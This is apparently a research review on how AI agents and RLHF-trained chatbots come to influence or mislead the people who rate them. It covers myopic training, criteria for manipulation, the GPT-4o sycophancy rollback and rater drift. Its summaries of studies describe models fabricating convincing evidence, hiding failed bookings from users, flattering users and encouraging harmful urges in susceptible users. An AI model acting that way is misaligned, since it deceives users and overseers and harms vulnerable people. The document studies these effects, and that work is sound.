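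Carroll and colleagues raise a different objection: a system that scores the future by a person's current judgement gains nothing directly from changing that judgement, but the future that scores best may still involve changing the person. Their example is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that scores the future by his present ambition will push him into poetry, where he will become someone who dislikes the result. They also warn of lock-in, where a system preserves the preferences it started with even after the person has good reason to revise them. An agent that rereads its reward function at every step reduces this danger, but they point out that updates may not help if the system has already shaped the person who provides them.

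Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the user's signals as evidence about a fixed target. Under similar assumptions, such an agent can't gain by changing the target, so its only possible reason to influence the signals is to make them more informative. That is a better aim than collecting praise, but it doesn't rule out misbehaviour. Knox and colleagues wanted their Tetris agent to misbehave so that it would get more examples to learn from. Everitt and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

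### How myopia can fail

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that removing the incentive by making an agent myopic is harder than it looks. This approach seems simpler because nothing that happens to the trainer later can count. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn that behaviour even with ample capacity and training. A change to the training method can *reveal* a hidden incentive, but the learner may still lack the ability or data to *pursue* it.

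In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating is like doing a trainer a small favour. The agent loses half a point now, but the trainer's better mood is worth one point on the next move. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per move and one that always defects averages −0.5, so there is an incentive to cooperate. A myopic agent should still defect, because defecting earns half a point more on the current move whatever the agent did before.

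A simple learner with a discount factor of 0 defected, as intended. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher and so were more likely to be copied. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating.

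Myopic Q-learning sometimes failed without any selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, its value estimates came mostly from cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, and defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5. This made cooperation look about as good as defection, although defection is better in both rows of the table.

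A TAMER agent could make a similar mistake, because Ĥ(s,a) also leaves out the trainer's state. If an agent tends to make several showy moves in a row, and those moves put the trainer in a generous mood, the agent will credit the later moves with some of the reward that came from the mood. The Tetris experiments didn't test for this.

The way researchers develop agents is a closer parallel to the selection result. If a team builds several versions of an agent and keeps the one whose trainers respond best, it is selecting for effects on trainers that the agent's own learning rule ignores. In their pilot, Peng and colleagues selected partly for successful training, which is a sensible criterion. In the Tetris study, a team that chose by the number of key presses would have picked the uncertainty graph, although the agents trained with it scored lowest.

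Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner does its trainer a favour, it then moves on and another learner gets the benefit. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most versions of the test. It didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests change faster and further. Shaping agents could rotate among trainers in the same way, but each trainer would have less chance to get to know an agent, and trainers' judgements depend partly on how they expect the agent to behave.

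A myopic objective can also account for the future if its signal depends on what happens later. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It chooses one video at a time, but its score depends on everything the user watches afterwards. If its owners keep retraining it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions become accurate enough, it will learn the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session.

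TAMER has part of this structure because the trainer's signal already reflects a long-term judgement. But the trainer is judging success at Tetris, not how much feedback they will give later. A TAMER agent can therefore choose moves that help it clear rows later without optimizing for future praise. That would change if trainers rewarded moves for keeping them entertained over the rest of the session.

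Short horizons can also create problems. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click may show clickbait, which leaves users disillusioned and less satisfied later. A longer horizon would include that later dissatisfaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is certain to remove every incentive for influence.

### Criteria for manipulation

Even a proven incentive wouldn't settle whether an agent manipulates its trainer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired, scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI fitness coach to nudge her. A nudge would energise her, and she would then want nudges even for times when she is tired. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would object to the conspiracy theories but accept the nudge, so the judgement must depend on something other than the numbers.

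*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* proposes incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four aspects of manipulation. The table applies them to four ways of influencing a trainer. Feigned uncertainty is hypothetical, and the other three come from the experiments with Sophie and the Tetris agents.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gaze | The designers wanted better-timed guidance | The designers' | Low, because the glances match the agent's estimates | A slower session |
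| Feigned uncertainty | The agent earns more when people help | The agent's, if it plans for the effect | High | Wasted help and false beliefs about the learner |
| True but distracting graph | The designers wanted more feedback | The designers', though not to distract | Low, because the instructions explained the graph | Possibly worse feedback |
| Staged mistakes | The designers wanted more feedback | The designers' | High, unless someone explains the rule | Worse learning and wasted effort |

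Honest gaze is the easiest to defend. It changes what the trainer does by giving accurate information, and the trainer would probably still want to respond to it after learning how it works. The trainer doesn't have to know the rule beforehand. Nobody told the teachers why Junior raised its head, but they responded correctly, and an explanation would have confirmed that.

Feigned uncertainty could look identical to real uncertainty. Suppose Sophie glanced between the bowl and the tray because glances had brought help in the past, even though her estimate for the bowl was far higher. A player who saw only her eyes couldn't detect the difference, but the designers could by comparing each glance with the values stored in the program.

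This case also shows a problem with requiring intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. An agent that predicted the player's reaction would meet this definition, but one that picked up the habit through trial and error, or through selection among many learners, might not. Both would mislead the player in the same way, so requiring this kind of intent would exclude some behaviour that the criteria should cover.

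*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we can also attribute intent to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects. This works well for the shaping experiments, because Knox and colleagues had a plan for the trainer even though the Tetris agent did not. If the staged mistakes were manipulative, the researchers were manipulating the trainer through the agent. Intent is harder to attribute when a system learns a tactic that its designers neither chose nor expected. In that case, it is more useful to ask whether the effects were foreseeable.

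The uncertainty graph shows that accurate information can still influence people badly. Since the information was accurate and the designers meant it to help, it seems better to call this a design mistake than manipulation. It would be manipulation if a company learned that its graph caused careless key presses and kept it because the presses looked like engagement. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes platforms whose design and graphics keep people there when they would rather leave. People may only put off an afternoon's laundry, but the lost time adds up over years.

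Openness doesn't always excuse influence either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* gives the example of a guilt trip, which can work even on someone who sees what is happening. One person teaching the robot Simon sometimes gave in to it out of pity. Simon's designers didn't intend this, but a company could design a robot to have that effect.

Staged mistakes are the strongest candidate for manipulation among the behaviours researchers tested, because they can mislead trainers about what the agent has learned and they made training less effective. Explaining the behaviour to trainers would remove much of the deception and might not reduce their feedback, since Peng and colleagues' trainers gave more feedback when they knew that their dog's behaviour depended on its confidence.

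Knox and colleagues advise that an agent shouldn't always use such power, because doing so takes human effort. They also treat respect for trainers as an aim separate from performance, and call it ethically questionable to deceive people to improve training.

A designer can add a penalty for using human effort to the agent's objective. In the blunder example, suppose the agent loses c in reward for each move the trainer watches. The blunder is then worthwhile only if (1 − c)(γ + γ² + γ³) exceeds 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 0.6 is enough to remove the incentive to blunder, and a penalty of two thirds removes it at any discount factor. The penalty would also discourage honest requests for help, so the designer would have to reward the agent separately for what it learns from the answers.

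## Learned influence over human raters in later systems

Researchers wrote the rules for Sophie's gaze and the Tetris agent's staged mistakes by hand. Some later systems have learned to win approval for work that doesn't deserve it. Most of them are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a collection of outputs, often by choosing the better of two. A program called a reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the system then trains on the predictions, usually with nobody watching. A rater therefore seldom sees one agent improve, and may never see the finished system.

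This arrangement changes the three channels through which a trainer's state affected feedback in interactive shaping:

- The amount of feedback. Developers decide how many outputs a paid rater judges, so this channel is mostly closed. It opens again when a company collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users, who vote only when they feel like it.
- What the feedback is aimed at. Each judgement belongs to a known output, so the program doesn't have to guess which action a key press was for. But a long answer can contain both a good argument and a false claim, and a single vote doesn't show which of them the rater was responding to.
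- The sign and size of the feedback. This channel survives best. Choosing between two outputs cancels out a standard that rises equally for both, but a rater who starts to care more about length, for example, may reverse the choice.

A system can get better ratings from people in two ways. In the notation used for shaping, feedback is H(s, a, z), where z is the person's state. The system can exploit a fixed weakness by finding outputs that the person overrates while z stays the same, or it can change z so that the person later judges the same output differently. To tell these apart, an experimenter could have people rate a fixed set of outputs, randomly assign each person to use one of two systems, and then have everyone rate the same set again. If the two groups' ratings move apart, the systems have changed the raters.

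### Outputs that look right

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, retells an early case from 2017. A simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. It started with random movements, and from time to time a person watched two clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The clips showed the scene from only one angle, and the system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand seemed to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

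There is no sign that this trick changed the raters, who couldn't judge depth well from that angle. If it had changed them, they might have started accepting clips they had rejected earlier.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in language models. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could check people's judgements against them.

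For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Then 35 experienced readers judged answers from before and after RLHF, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew which version had produced an output. RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three settings, but people approved more outputs and made more mistakes:

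| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, raters were less accurate than chance. The model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterward the made-up evidence was more convincing, and the model contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong answer. Its wrong programs also became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before RLHF (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness doesn't seem to explain their mistakes.

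When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

These raters took no part in the training, so the model could not have adapted to them. It learned to exploit a substitute for human judgement, and people shared some of that substitute's weaknesses. The same people judged both versions, so the extra mistakes came from the outputs and not from a change in the raters. A convincing wrong answer might also leave people worse at judging the next one. The researchers could have tested this by giving raters ordinary outputs before and after a run of misleading ones and comparing their error rates.

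In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code and reported serious problems. The code had cut the passages accompanying the questions so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct.

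Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but with full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages and a reward model that couldn't see the passage, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling as it had in the original setup. They count reward hacking only when reward rises and accuracy falls, so they conclude that it had disappeared. But a model whose accuracy stays flat can still become more convincing, and they didn't repeat the tests with people. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

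Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that cutting text short is common in practice, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long source.

I think the study's measurements of people's mistakes are still valid, because these outputs did mislead people. The study is much weaker evidence about how often RLHF has this effect when the model and its reward model both have the information they need.

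### Learning which users to mislead

The model in Wen and colleagues' study had no information about the people who would judge it, but a chatbot that learns from its own users' votes may get a lot of information about them from their messages. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users simulated by other language models. After each batch of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot held the next batch.

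The chatbots had gone through safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to tell users that a ticket booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to vote the chatbot down for mentioning one. It also learned to agree strongly with whatever view users seemed to hold when they asked about politics.

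In a third test, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as using drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge, and the rest rewarded it for sensible advice. The chatbot learned to give each group the response it rewarded, even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement.

Training favours a chatbot that encourages susceptible users and gives everyone else good advice, however few susceptible users there are, provided that it can recognise them. Suppose that 2 users in 100 give one point for encouragement and nothing for good advice, and the other 98 do the opposite. A chatbot that advises everyone well earns 98 points, one that encourages everyone earns 2, and one that gives each group what it rewards earns all 100.

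Williams and colleagues made it fairly easy for the chatbot to recognize susceptible users by giving them backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on it. The result held up when the backgrounds left this out, but it still required some clue about which users were susceptible. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about them, unless the raters talk to it themselves.

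The therapist chatbot exploited a fixed weakness. Each conversation contained only one reply, so making a user more dependent could not help the chatbot with later replies.

The fourth test comes closer to changing the rater. A simulated user unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking, asked for advice, decided what to do, and then continued the conversation. Williams and colleagues gave users who went ahead a good experience, which could lead them to rate later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and users became much more likely to go ahead.

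Unlike any of the shaping agents, this test meets all four premises for an influence incentive. The votes depended on the user's state, the chatbot's advice changed that state, its objective included the later votes, and it learned the tactic in training. However, the user was a program, and Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic. A study with people could use a harmless choice, such as which film to watch, randomly give participants one-sided or balanced advice, and then ask them all to rate the same later replies.

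The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little for the therapist chatbot, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the booking chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapist chatbot's scores were the same as before training.

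More recent work also suggests that one test can't measure how manipulative a model is in general. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six language models in 13,590 scenarios, in settings such as negotiation, debate and sales. The study ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of five settings, and the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales. The incentives came from instructions and the rules of each setting, so the study doesn't show that human ratings taught the models to manipulate.

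### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

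OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the votes probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the votes. The votes are therefore a plausible cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown how much they contributed.

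User approval also influenced the decision to launch. The usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. As in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, choosing the version that scores best with users could favour a model that influences them, even if training alone would not teach it to.

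OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's account does not show that the update changed users. People who already liked flattery could have voted for it from the first day. OpenAI could have tested this by having users of both versions rate the same set of frank and flattering answers before and after a few weeks of use. If the preference for flattery grew more among users of the new version, that would be evidence that the update had changed them.

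*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* cites research on chatbots in general that followed people over time and found that those who chose to use a chatbot more were also more dependent on it. This doesn't establish that the kind of chatbot interaction people were assigned caused the dependence, and people already inclined to depend on a chatbot may have used it more.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people like an answer at first and regret it later. But it also means the objective counts feedback given after the chatbot has had time to change the users.

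Carroll and colleagues give the example of a user who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. A measure of long-term satisfaction would count this outcome as a success.

### Raters whose criteria shift as they judge

A system's outputs can also change the people who judge them even when the system isn't learning. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners develop automatic checks for a language model whose task was to pick out well-known people and things mentioned in 100 tweets. The practitioners graded its outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and chose criteria for the checks.

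Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output containing an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Unlike the dog's trainers, who had expected more from a dog that had already behaved well, these two came to expect less from a model that kept falling short.

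Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They suspect people's criteria may never settle, because they depend on the outputs people happen to see. Grades can also hide the drift. One participant said they had twice given a thumbs-down just to be consistent with earlier grades.

Participants said they had changed their minds, so their criteria almost certainly shifted. The cause is less clear, because spending up to 40 minutes on the task might have shifted their criteria regardless of the outputs they saw. An experimenter could test whether the outputs mattered by randomly assigning people to see mostly good or mostly bad ones, then having everyone grade the same mixed set.

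In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) looked for shifts over a longer period. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate AI-generated research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers also rated one human-written idea in both sessions, without knowing that it would be repeated.

The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .12). Individual ratings were only moderately consistent. A person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points for Zhang and colleagues to be confident that the person's opinion had changed. The study therefore shows that researchers' ratings are unstable, but it does not show that their standards moved in a particular direction, which "drifts" in the title might suggest.

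Between the sessions, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune the program that selected the AI ideas. The new selection appeared better, but the improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's score. This is a reason not to treat one set of ratings as permanent. But the correction relies on a single idea per person, so it is imprecise and could hide a real improvement. Every researcher also saw AI ideas in both sessions, so the study can't show whether those ideas changed how they judged the repeated one. A comparison group that saw only human ideas would help answer this.

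Changes in procedure can also look like changes in raters. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who relied on cues such as an answer's length and number of references, and whose judgements drifted over several rounds. The third round used a more analytical approach, so some of the drift may come from the new procedure. Relying on length is a fixed weakness that a system could exploit without changing the evaluators. The researchers could have measured drift separately by having evaluators judge some answers again under the same procedure.

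The Chatbot Arena research on increasingly harsh raters provides stronger evidence of a shift in how people judged chatbots, because it compared judgements of unchanged models over time. But other things also changed in that period, so it doesn't show whether better chatbots made people harsher.

### Changing how people choose on purpose

Designers can also set out to change how people give preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the assumptions built into the program that learns from them. Two of the researchers, Knox and Stone, had created TAMER.

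A learning program needs a theory of why someone prefers one stretch of behaviour to another. One common theory is that people compare partial return, the reward earned during each stretch. Another is that they compare regret, which measures how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions.

The two theories can rank the same pair of paths differently. In the researchers' delivery game, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. In an invented example, it starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 45. On one path it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, and on the other it makes three moves towards the goal.

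| | Partial return | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away, with two coins | −1 | −1 + 42 = 41 | 4 |
| Towards the goal | −3 | −3 + 48 = 45 | 0 |

Someone who compares partial return will choose the first path, and someone who compares regret will choose the second. If the learning program assumes the wrong rule, it will misinterpret the choice.

The researchers showed each group of about 40 people one of these numbers, without telling them to use it. Both displays moved choices significantly towards the matching theory, compared with a control group (p < .01). A display can therefore influence choices while it is visible, but people may have gone back to their usual way of choosing once it was gone.

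In the next experiment, people learned to calculate either partial return or regret themselves, and then made choices without seeing the numbers. Ten people in each group judged the same 50 pairs of paths. Both kinds of training again brought choices significantly closer to the theory that people had learned (p < .01). Programs that learned from the choices of people trained in regret behaved well more often than programs that learned from the control group's choices, but training in partial return gave comparatively poor results.

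This is stronger evidence that raters changed than anything in the chatbot studies, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and gave every group the same pairs. All the groups had also learned the same scoring rules for the game, so the difference seems to lie in how people turned those scores into choices, which is what the researchers wanted to change. But the researchers caused this change, not the agent on the screen.

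The researchers also tested whether the training carried over to a new spaceship game with different scoring. People who had learned partial return still followed it significantly more than the control group, but people who had learned regret did not. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game had tired them out.

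A simpler method, changing only the wording of the question, also moved choices towards the intended theory, but the effect was significant only for some theories and settings. The researchers could test whether any of these methods has a lasting effect by bringing people back a week later and asking them the original question about new pairs.
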